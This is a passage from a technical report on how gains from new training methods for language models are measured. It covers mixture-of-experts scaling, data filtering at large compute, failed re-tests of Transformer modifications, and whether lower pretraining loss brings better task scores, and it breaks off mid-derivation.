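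The estimates differ by a factor of ten on the size of the gain, but much less on its growth. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the last column implies that the lead over dense models grows by between 0% and 15% a year. In Gundlach's account, the lead over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. A developer who has already switched to a mixture of experts can therefore expect only a modest further efficiency gain as budgets grow.

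All of these figures count operations. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also finds, at five budgets, that sparser models reach a lower loss for the same FLOP, but as its title indicates, the most compute-efficient model need not be the best one for a cluster. Models with many experts hold far more parameters in memory, and the chips must exchange more data. Tian's team says its measure leaves out these demands, so the gain in chip time could be smaller than the gain in FLOP, and could grow differently with scale.

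### A gain that shrinks

Developers usually train only on web data that passes a quality filter. In small runs, a good filter is one of the most effective improvements. Gundlach's team cites a study that claims a tenfold efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered dataset, based on comparisons at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how that gain changes as compute grows and the supply of text stays fixed. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of the sample. The lightest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens. RefinedWeb, a set of standard clean-up rules, kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1%. They then trained dense Transformers of many sizes on each version, for as many passes over the text as helped, and measured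 the loss on three other collections of text.

With a model of 15 million parameters, unfiltered text looked unlikely to beat the four lighter filters, however long training went on. With 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training. Across all the runs, unfiltered text went from worst at low compute to best at high compute. The compute-equivalent gain from filtering therefore starts well above 1, falls to 1 where filtered and unfiltered text perform equally well, and then drops below 1, meaning that filtered text needs more compute to reach the same performance.

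The result depends on text running out. A filter leaves less text, so a large training run must repeat the same pages, and earlier work found that the benefit of repetition fades after about four passes. Rejected pages still contain something a large model can learn. Mohri's team tested an extreme case by adding documents with their words in random order. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most mixtures that included these documents than without them. The team's explanation is that a large enough model can keep the bad text from interfering with the good.

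They next enlarged the sample to 10 billion tokens to see how the point at which unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb would move. For a model with a billion parameters, this crossing came after about one pass over the smallest sample and about ten passes over the largest. A model with 80 million parameters showed no crossing on the largest sample. Two ways of extrapolating the pattern to a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl both put the crossing near 10³⁰ FLOP.

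Mohri's team estimates that today's largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The crossing is 2,000 times higher, or a little over five years away if compute budgets keep growing 4.1-fold a year. Its location is extrapolated from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion. The experiments used only dense models, with no synthetic data or later stages of training, and changing any of these could move the crossing. The results therefore give no reason to drop filters now, and Mohri's team says so for developers short of compute. But they do show that a filter's gain at a small budget is a poor estimate of its gain at a large one.

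A developer can soften the effect by loosening the filter as budgets grow. Goyal and colleagues had already recommended this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), arguing that the right threshold depends on the model's compute budget. With a well-chosen threshold, the gain would shrink towards 1 without falling below it. But Gundlach's team cites work from 2022 in which a good enough way of choosing examples made the loss fall faster than a power law, which would make the gain grow with scale.

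### What would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would train the old and new methods at the same series of compute budgets, spanning several orders of magnitude. It would retune each method at every budget and let each use its own best split between model size and data. The split matters because, in Clark's result, a fixed amount of data made a growing gain look like a shrinking one. In this experiment, the slope of the gain against the new method's budget would show whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale.

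This is feasible for LSTMs. At 40% of an H100 chip's peak speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 3,500 hours on one chip. LSTMs would use the chip less efficiently, since they must read text in order, and tuning would multiply the chip time, but the total would still be far below the 2.1 million hours that gpt-oss-120b took. The possible outcomes also differ enough to distinguish. If the slope that Gundlach's team measured persists, an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP on their data should end with a loss of about 3.2. If its curve instead runs parallel to the Transformer's from the point where the gain was 29-fold, the loss should be about 2.9. A loss well above 3.2 would suggest that LSTMs level off, in which case the Transformer's gain is larger than anyone has estimated.

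Mixture-of-experts models need a more expensive test because the estimates differ most at large compute budgets. One run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 350,000 H100-hours, and a fair comparison needs a dense model trained with similar compute, plus tuning for both. If Tian's formula is right, researchers measuring the gain at that budget would also need to know how dense models perform with up to ten times more compute. A company that trains large models could run this test, but a university group probably could not.

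Reinforcement learning is even harder to test. Tillman, writing for Forethought, thinks its gains probably grow with scale. A model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, and several papers report that small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. But nobody has published a curve of these gains against compute like the ones for pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of training, so its effect depends on the data and on every earlier stage. Its main value may be in helping models with tasks unlike those they trained on, and Tillman knows of no agreed way to measure that.

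## Why methods that win in small experiments can fail in large ones

Developers test most new ideas in small training runs because testing every idea in a large one would cost too much. The scaling fits in the last section assume that each method trains properly at every size. But a method can look better in a small test because of how researchers set up the comparison, or it can stop working when they enlarge the model.

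### A badly tuned baseline

Developers usually start training with a high learning rate and lower it step by step, and a model tends to reach its best performance only once the rate has fallen all the way. Suppose researchers plan 100,000 steps each for an old method, which takes 16 hours, and a new one, which takes 12. If they compare the two at 12 hours, the old method has done 75,000 steps and its learning rate is still high, so the new method looks much faster. If they had planned the old method's schedule to end at 12 hours, the two might have scored the same.

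In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found this flaw in the papers behind four of the six training speed-ups they tested. Two of the speed-ups train only part of the network at times, two select the most informative examples, and two, Lion and Sophia, are optimizers, which are procedures for adjusting a model's parameters. The team trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT and another Google model, T5-Base, on a single GPU for 6, 12 or 24 hours. Every method, including the ordinary one, followed a learning-rate schedule that ended when the time ran out.

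After 24 hours, none of the six methods gave better task scores than ordinary training. Three of them do extra computation at each step, but that only partly explains the result, because ordinary training still matched them when Kaddour's team left that computation out of the count.

### Gains that disappear with longer training

One of the six methods did help in short runs. Layer stacking trains a shallow network, which takes little compute, then doubles its depth by copying the trained layers and continues training. The table shows T5-Base's scores on a test of following written instructions.

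| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking scored 38.9 after 6 hours, and ordinary training needed more than 12 hours to match that. Measured in GPU time, the compute-equivalent gain was therefore more than 2 in the 6-hour test. In the 24-hour test, ordinary training did better, so the gain was below 1.

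Kaddour's team trained for longer without enlarging the model. Longer training brings any method closer to the best that a model of that size can do, so an early advantage shrinks. A developer with more compute would normally also train a larger model, and the gain might then last longer. The quality filters that Mohri's team tested lost their advantage for a related reason. Only the large runs exhausted the filtered text.

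### Gains that depend on the original set-up

A gain can also depend on the code and settings its inventors used. In the Google study *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, with a baseline model of 223 million parameters. They used the same training settings for nearly every variant and held either the number of parameters or the number of operations roughly constant. They measured loss on held-out web text, then trained each model further on language understanding, summarising and answering questions. They tested translation separately.

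Narang's team reported results for 51 variants, of which 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline, five of them by only about 0.01 or less. Of the other ten, five used a gated activation function, which is a small change to the formula inside each layer, and one used a simpler way of normalising the numbers that pass through the network. The remaining four ran more slowly than the baseline. The team noticed that the successful changes were often minor, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

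Identical settings might have put some methods at a disadvantage, so Narang's team tried 25 other configurations of one method that had failed, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. The original configuration had a loss of 2.40 early in training, against 2.182 for the baseline. Only two of the 25 improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied all said it was correct.

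That is decent evidence that many published gains don't carry over to another team's code. It is weaker evidence about larger runs, because every model was about the same size, so a method that helps only at scale would count as a failure.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer modifications and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model by its average on 12 standard tests. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points, and it averaged 48.3% with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so a reported gain of less than about half a point could be luck.

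Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But even if 19 methods were all useless, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one would look like a winner at the usual 5% threshold. After the team tightened the threshold to allow for this, only two modifications still passed. Softpick, which sets weak connections between words to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its numbers, gained 0.7.

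### Gains that do not multiply

Even gains that hold up individually can combine to less than expected. Gundlach and colleagues found that their modern Transformer reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss as an LSTM by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the separate gains of its components predicted a factor of 21.7.

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the newer Transformer components, whose combined gain was predicted to be 3.55-fold but measured at 1.33-fold. The switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer was worth about sixfold in both calculations. Gundlach's team had estimated each component's separate gain by replacing it in the modern model with an older alternative, one component at a time. For example, normalising before each layer's main computation instead of after it was worth 1.87-fold, and a newer way of encoding word positions was worth 1.44-fold.

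The team compares testing an old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. Some of the car's poor performance would come from the mismatch, but all of it would be counted against the engine. The value of an optimizer also depends on the model it trains. Adam helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The 1.33 and 7.9 figures come from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach's team compared individual training runs instead, the newer components gave a 2.7-fold gain and the whole change from the LSTM gave a 5.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total under both measurements, but the error could be modest for the newer components.

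A developer can avoid this problem by measuring each method on top of everything already adopted. If the first change halves the compute needed to reach some loss, and the second cuts what remains by a third, the total gain at that loss is exactly threefold. The problem arises when people add up gains that different teams measured against different baselines. Estimates based on released models, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, avoid it because they compare whole training recipes.

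### Runs that break down

Zhao's team then tested some of the same modifications in a model with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, one of the two that had passed the stricter test, failed in all three attempts. Each time, its calculations broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked. The method normalises numbers after part of each layer's computation, which is known to let those numbers vary more widely in deeper layers. The smaller model had 24 layers and the larger one 28, and the team thinks the extra layers caused the failure.

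Two other modifications failed at this size, though both had already scored below the baseline in the smaller model. In one, the size of the parameter adjustments computed during training grew from 27 to 1,578 over about 1,600 steps before the run collapsed. The other ran normally until about step 15,000 and collapsed at step 18,300, wasting the compute used for some 40% of the planned training.

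Zhao and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so better settings might have prevented all three failures. They also did not repeat the failed runs on other hardware.

All seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 points at the smaller scale. But the smaller tests poorly predicted which modifications would help most. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and the new leader was a combination that had not clearly beaten the baseline in the smaller model.

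The evidence has two weaknesses. All seven comparisons rely on a single training run of the larger baseline. The larger models also saw the same 23 billion tokens as the smaller ones, or about 8 tokens per parameter instead of 19, so model size and tokens per parameter changed at the same time.

A method can also be more valuable than its measured compute saving if it makes training more stable. Gundlach's team found that some components, such as newer normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules, save little compute but make training more reliable. Comparing the FLOP needed to reach equal loss doesn't measure that benefit.

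### Settings that must change with size

The best learning rate depends on the size of the model. When Gundlach's team searched for it, each trial used 5% of the normal training data, so the eight trials at each size used 40% as much compute as a full run. Developers can't spend that much compute on a search for the largest models, so they have to extrapolate the best rate from smaller ones. If the extrapolation is worse for a new method than for a familiar one, the new method will seem to lose its advantage as models grow.

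This kind of mistake distorted Kaplan's scaling law and the recipe it gave for dividing compute between model size and data. According to later studies that Gundlach's team cites, the recipe went wrong partly because Kaplan's team used small models and gave every run the same warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises), though the warm-up should have changed with model size.

The optimizer Muon shows that a method that wins in small experiments can still work in large ones if developers adapt it. Keller Jordan developed it in 2024 and became known for it through public contests to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants could build on the previous record, so Muon had to beat a baseline that several people had already tuned.

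In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that the Muon optimizer needed two changes for larger models. One was weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. The other rescaled the adjustments to suit each group of parameters. In Moonshot's scaling experiments, Muon with both changes needed about half the compute of AdamW, the standard optimizer. The company then used this version to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters.

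Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and had to limit some of the values inside the network to keep training stable. Muon therefore works at that size, but the twofold saving is less certain there, because it was measured on smaller models and Moonshot did not publish a matching Kimi K2 run with AdamW.

### Testing at rising scales

OpenAI tested new techniques in increasingly large runs before training GPT-4.5. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of its pretraining, and two colleagues described the work in a 2025 talk. According to a column by the Japanese company Timewell, the tests began about a year before the main run. The team started from GPT-4's configuration, which they knew was stable, added new elements one at a time and checked that each still worked as the scale grew. Promising results from small experiments often disappear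 or reverse in large ones, according to the column.

Adding elements one at a time also avoids the multiplication problem, because each gain is measured on top of the last. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the talk, quotes one speaker mentioning "a number of very large de-risking runs", but it doesn't give the number of techniques that failed.

Large runs also have problems that don't appear in small ones. OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one had enough chips. Data was also scarcer relative to compute than it had been for earlier models. A method that only reduces the compute needed per token can win a small test, where text is plentiful, but help little in a run that is short of data.

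In its work on mixture-of-experts models, described earlier, Ant Group also went from many small compute budgets to one larger run. This is closer to a published test at increasing scales than anything OpenAI has released, but it covers only one method.

Inventing a method often takes much less compute than confirming it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half used less compute than GPT-2's training run. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One of Zhao's runs with 1.2 billion parameters took about four times as much.

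Testing nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP, in many cases because the method performs the same calculation more efficiently and needs no full training run to check the result. Some of these tests still needed many chips. To test ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across chips, researchers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. For the other 27 methods, the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year.

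Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow the invention of methods dramatically. His figures show how little compute researchers used to find methods that turned out to work. Because they leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that checked whether a method still helped at scale, they don't include all the compute it took to learn which methods would work.

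### How many methods survive

The three studies that re-tested published methods give low survival rates, though each sets a different standard.

| Study | Methods tested | Standard | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 51 | Lower loss than the baseline at about the same size | 15 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | 6 | Better task scores after 24 hours on one GPU | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 | Clear gain at 1.2 billion parameters, then stable training and a gain at 3 billion | 1 |

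Zhao's team counts only about five meaningful improvements in the 2021 study, which is closer to its own result. But the 1 in the last row is a strict count, since seven modifications beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters and the team did not try all 19 at that size. Even those runs used only about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, less than a millionth of the compute in today's largest pretraining runs.

None of these rates measures what share of the methods that win in a leading developer's small tests also work in its largest models. No developer appears to have published that figure, and it can't be calculated from Barnett's list, which contains only methods that developers adopted.

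A useful record would list every method a developer tried, including the failures, and give each one's gain over a retuned baseline at several budgets, such as 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would include results from several random starts at the smaller budgets and note which methods were already in the recipe. Researchers could then compare the average gain at each budget to see whether small tests overstate the gains at larger ones.

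Developers would also have to allow for luck. Suppose a developer tests 100 methods that do nothing, and the measured gains vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10%. Around 16 methods will appear to save at least 10% of the compute. If the developer tests only those 16 in larger runs, their average gain will fall to about zero, and gains will seem to shrink with scale. Repeating the small tests of the winners with new random seeds would show which ones were lucky. The developer should also test a few randomly chosen losers in larger runs, since a method whose gain grows with scale may do badly in a small test.

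The large runs account for most of the cost. At the chip speed assumed earlier, testing 20 methods in one 10²⁴-FLOP run each would take about 7 million H100-hours, more than three times what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. The leading companies have presumably already collected parts of this record while preparing their own models.

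## Whether lower pretraining loss brings better task performance

Most controlled comparisons of training methods measure pretraining loss. Gundlach and colleagues count the compute each method needs to reach a fixed loss, and the teams that found growing gains for mixture-of-experts models also fitted their formulas to loss. But people judge the strongest models by what they can do. To estimate how much a gain on loss improves frontier capability, a forecaster needs to know how loss changes with training compute and how task scores change with loss.

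### Chaining the two curves

Let *L*(*C*) be the loss that a method reaches with compute *C*, and let *g*(*L*) be the task score at loss *L*. A developer with compute *C* then gets a score of *g*(*L*(*C*)). Suppose the old and new methods share the same *g*, and a lower loss always means a higher score. Two models with equal loss then have equal scores, so a method that matches a loss with a quarter of the compute also matches the score with a quarter of the compute, whatever the shape of *g*.

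If the two methods have different curves from loss to score, the gain changes. Suppose the new method's models score as well as old models whose loss is lower by δ. If *e* is the new model's loss above the floor, the power law multiplies the gain measured on loss by

$$\left(\frac{e}{e-\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.10, *e* = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, this factor is 1.9. If the new models instead score like old ones whose loss is 0.05 higher, the factor is 0.55, which reduces a twofold gain on loss to about 1.1. The same mismatch matters more in larger runs, which have less excess loss. When *e* is 0.4, a δ of 0.05 gives a factor of 3.8.

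### When the training text stays the same

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted both curves for one family of models. They trained 104 Transformers, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. Some models were over-trained, meaning that they saw far more text than the most compute-efficient recipe recommends for their size. Developers do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The team related the average error on 17 tests to the loss with

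$$\text{error} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L},$$

where ε is the error of a very poor model, and *k* and γ set how quickly the error falls as the loss improves.

They then forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used 20 times less compute. The table shows how far the forecast error rates were from the measured ones, as a percentage of the measured rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
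|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The forecast of the average was excellent, but forecasts for single tests were often poor. The forecast for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, was off by up to 82%. Predicting the average accurately also required more compute, since fitting the curve for task error took about ten times as much as fitting the one for loss. Without the largest model in the fit, the error of the RedPajama forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

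Gadre's team chose the 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model, with 154 million parameters, scored at least 10 points above chance. This removed tests that would mostly have added noise, but it also removed tests of abilities that appear only in larger models.

Gadre's models shared one basic design, so they can't show whether different methods follow the same curve from loss to score. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of models saved during training. It compared Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design and updates a running summary of the text as it processes each token. When Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text had the same loss, they did about equally well on the tests. Changing the tokenizer moved the curve slightly, and changing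 the model size or the optimizer's settings barely moved it.

This is the best evidence that a compute saving measured on loss carries over to task performance, at least for changes in architecture or optimizer. But Mayilvahanan's team measured test performance as the loss on the correct answer, which is smoother than the share of questions a model gets right. Most of the models were also small by current standards.

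Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it only when the training data stay fixed. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order.) *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds the same pattern across different ways of expanding a limited supply of training data. Its runs fall on a single curve when average accuracy on five tests is plotted against loss, whatever the expansion method or model size.

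Task scores are still worse than loss for choosing between methods. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) used eight common tests to look for the best batch size, the number of examples a model processes between updates to its weights. Accuracy on individual tests varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next, particularly in small models. When the task results showed a clear best batch size, it was close to the best one for loss. Researchers with small budgets therefore have good reason to compare methods by loss, even if they care only about task performance.

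### Tasks that do not follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted scores on all 46 of Gadre's tests against loss. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly on only 18 tests (39%). On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no trend that the researchers could separate from noise.

Both papers can be right, since they use the same models. Irregularities in single tests partly cancel out when the tests are averaged, and Gadre's team averaged only tests on which small models had made some progress. A forecaster can therefore expect a broad average to improve as loss falls, but cannot expect the same of any particular ability.

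Some of the irregularity comes from the testing rather than the models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tests used in both Gadre's study and a later one by Magnusson and colleagues. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but improved steadily in Magnusson's, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

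Models with equal loss can also have different task scores. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports three such cases. Models kept improving on tasks after their loss had stopped falling, larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and ordinary training gave better task results than adversarial training, which steers the model away from good solutions. The differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum. A gain measured on loss is therefore least reliable as a guide to task performance once the old method has levelled off, which is also when the compute-equivalent gain over that method is hardest to define.

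Two studies from 2026 found that, among methods in ordinary use, lower pretraining loss did not always come with better task performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied how strongly training shrinks a model's parameters, then trained the finished models further on reasoning problems. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better after this extra training, but in three of the five groups of models, some did worse than others with higher loss.

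*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared low-rank methods, which save memory or compute by compressing the parameters or the adjustments to them. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size, lower even than ordinary training. CoLA was not among the best two on perplexity, but it led on several categories of task at two of the sizes. Across 90 checkpoints, predictions based on perplexity alone had a correlation of about 0.87 with task results. Adding eight measures of the models' internal structure raised the correlation to about 0.9.

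A correlation of 0.87 is high, but it covers models whose losses differ widely, while two competing methods often have nearly equal losses. Under the power law with α = 0.10, doubling compute efficiency removes only about 7% of the excess loss. The method with the higher loss can therefore still score better on tasks if its loss converts into task scores modestly better. Loss is a good guide to whether a much larger run will be better, but it is less reliable for choosing between two similar methods.

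Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made later in training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining, during which results on the company's tests kept improving as it used more compute.

### Jumps in ability, and jumps in the score

A small fall in loss can go with a large jump on a task. Part of the reason can be the scoring. Suppose a test accepts an answer only if every token is correct. If the average loss on each token of the answer is *L*, the model gets a typical token right with a probability of about *e*^(−*L*), and an answer of ℓ tokens with a probability of about

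$$e^{-\ell L}.$$

Gadre and colleagues quote this formula from Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that many sudden jumps come from the choice of score. The table applies it to three answer lengths.

| Loss per token of the answer | 1-token answer | 10-token answer | 30-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | about 0% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 5% |

The model improves by the same amount in every column. The one-token test shows steady progress, while the ten-token test shows almost none and then a sudden jump. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers would remove most of the difference.

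The compute-equivalent gain is the same on all three tests, because models with equal loss have equal scores on each one. But the gain is more useful to a developer on some tests than on others. Doubling effective compute might add almost nothing to a score near zero and many points to one that has begun to rise. A forecaster therefore can't use a multiplier measured on loss, even an exact one, to predict which new tasks a model will solve.

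Not every jump in task performance is an artefact of scoring. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work on abilities that remain "stubbornly emergent" after researchers change the metric. A curve fitted before such a jump does not help predict when it will come.

### Why loss cannot compare different training texts

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Heavily filtered text may be more uniform, and so easier to predict, than a random sample of the web. If each model is tested on held-out pages from its own training collection, the one trained on filtered text may have a lower loss without being better at other tasks.

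Measuring every model's loss on the same third text removes that problem, but the result then depends on which text the researcher picks. Lourie, Hu and Cho show this with models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and on RedPajama, a more varied collection. They plotted the models' scores on HellaSwag (choosing likely continuations) and CoQA (answering questions asked in conversation) against loss, measured first on C4 and then on a collection of computer code.

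| Test | Loss measured on web pages | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | C4 and RedPajama look the same | C4 looks better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns show the same models and scores. Only the losses differ, and this reverses the apparent ranking of the training texts on CoQA. Similarly, Mayilvahanan found that changing the training text shifted the whole curve relating loss to test performance, and that even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly.

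Researchers who measure efficiency gains by loss therefore have to hold the training text fixed, so their estimates leave out the benefit of better text. The total gain Gundlach's team reports, for example, includes no gain from data.

The same problem affects tests of data filters. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text does better than filtered text once enough compute is used to train on a fixed pool of data. They relied mainly on loss because scores on common tests were noisier. They cite an earlier study in which filtering for quality improved task scores without reducing loss on high-quality text. Filtering may therefore stop helping at a different compute budget for tasks than for loss.

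*TBDFiltering* (2026) directly measured how a data filter affects task performance. It trained Google's Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens, chosen either at random or with the filter, and the filtered version did significantly better on eight common tests. This is a performance gain at a fixed budget, and converting it into a compute multiplier would require runs of several sizes.

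*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, argues that better data has mattered far more than most of the recent changes to models. Millidge counts Muon and smaller experts among the minor improvements and thinks that analyses based on FLOP miss the effect of data. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls the essay the best argument he knows of for crediting most software progress to data, but he isn't yet fully convinced that the numbers add up. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. However, that spending includes reinforcement learning environments, and it reflects how much companies value data rather than how much compute the data saves.

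### Seven recipes crossed with seven collections

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han reported an experiment that separates the two sources of progress by scoring models on tasks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully documented open model. The earliest text collection is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select pages from a far larger crawl.

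They trained combinations of these at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and chose the best split between model size and data by loss on held-out text from the same collection. Loss was a fair guide here because the models in each comparison had trained on the same text. To compare different training texts, they used OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

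Patel and Han then calculated compute-equivalent gains from the OLMES scores. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they report a 12.0-fold gain from six years of better text and a 3.7-fold gain from six years of better recipes. By their measure, a model trained on the 2025 text with about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP scores as well as one trained on the 2019 text with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| | Better recipes | Better text | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
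| Gain per year | 1.24x | 1.51x | 1.57x |
| Gain over six years | 3.7x | 12.0x | about 15x |

The last entry follows from the yearly rate of 1.57. Multiplying 3.7 by 12.0 would give 44-fold, almost three times as much. Patel and Han describe the two sources of progress as mostly independent, because a formula that adds a recipe effect to a text effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid of 49 combinations. But adding effects on scores is equivalent to multiplying compute gains only if scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination. Their joint figure suggests that scores do not rise this way, so the separate gains can't safely be multiplied.

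Even the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is well below the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. Patel and Han suggest their runs were too small to benefit from scale-dependent methods. They also used one tokenizer throughout, which excludes any gain from better tokenizers.

Some of the results also depend on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and code, scored much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because OLMES questions are written in ordinary English prose. A coding test might have reversed the order. The GPT-NeoX recipe, which is later than GPT-2's, scored lower at 10¹⁹ FLOP even though it had a lower loss on the same educational web text. Patel and Han think noise in the tests may explain this, but it could also be a real case where lower loss didn't bring better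 task performance.

Patel and Han acknowledge that the recipes' 3.7-fold gain is less certain than its published error range suggests, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to such settings. They could not recover a reliable scaling law from 16 combinations of settings at each model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% in models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% in models with 134 million. Poor tuning may therefore have distorted Patel and Han's smallest runs most.

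The largest question is whether the ratio between data and recipes would hold at the frontier. Today's largest pretraining runs use about 50 million times as much compute as a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, based on Mohri's estimate of their size. Patel and Han think better recipes have been valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down and by fitting models onto more chips. A small run that would have worked without these improvements gains little from them.

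They also expect better text to matter less in larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and bad pages. Leading developers train models on up to 100 times as much text as would be most compute-efficient, so if they filtered strictly, they would have to repeat the same pages many times. This agrees with what Mohri's team found.

The gain from UltraFineWeb's better selection may shrink as compute budgets grow, but the gain from its size increases. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A run of 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. Patel and Han's experiment hardly measures the gain from size, because its largest runs stop just before OpenWebText runs out.

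Repeating the grid at 10²² FLOP would show which effect is stronger. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one run for each of the 49 combinations would take about 170,000 H100-hours, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. Tuning and the search for the best model sizes would add several times that. The researchers would also need harder tests, since ten easy ones distinguish less well between better models.

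## Why efficiency cannot be measured at performance levels not yet reached

Patel and Han could measure six years of progress in training text because models trained on the 2019 collection could match, with more compute, the scores of models trained on the 2025 one. Researchers cannot make this comparison for a record score. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the institute's index of AI capabilities in September 2026 with 166 points. To calculate a fixed-performance gain at 166, a researcher would divide the compute an older method needed to reach that score by the compute Astra needed. No older method has reached it, so the first figure is unknown.

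### One equation with two unknowns

A rising record mixes the effects of larger training runs and better methods. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to their capability scale, *k* measures what extra compute adds and *b* the quality of the method. If the record rises by Δ in a year while the compute behind it grows by a factor *g*, then

$$\Delta = k\ln g + \Delta b,$$

and the yearly efficiency gain is

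$$e^{\Delta b/k} = \frac{e^{\Delta/k}}{g}.$$

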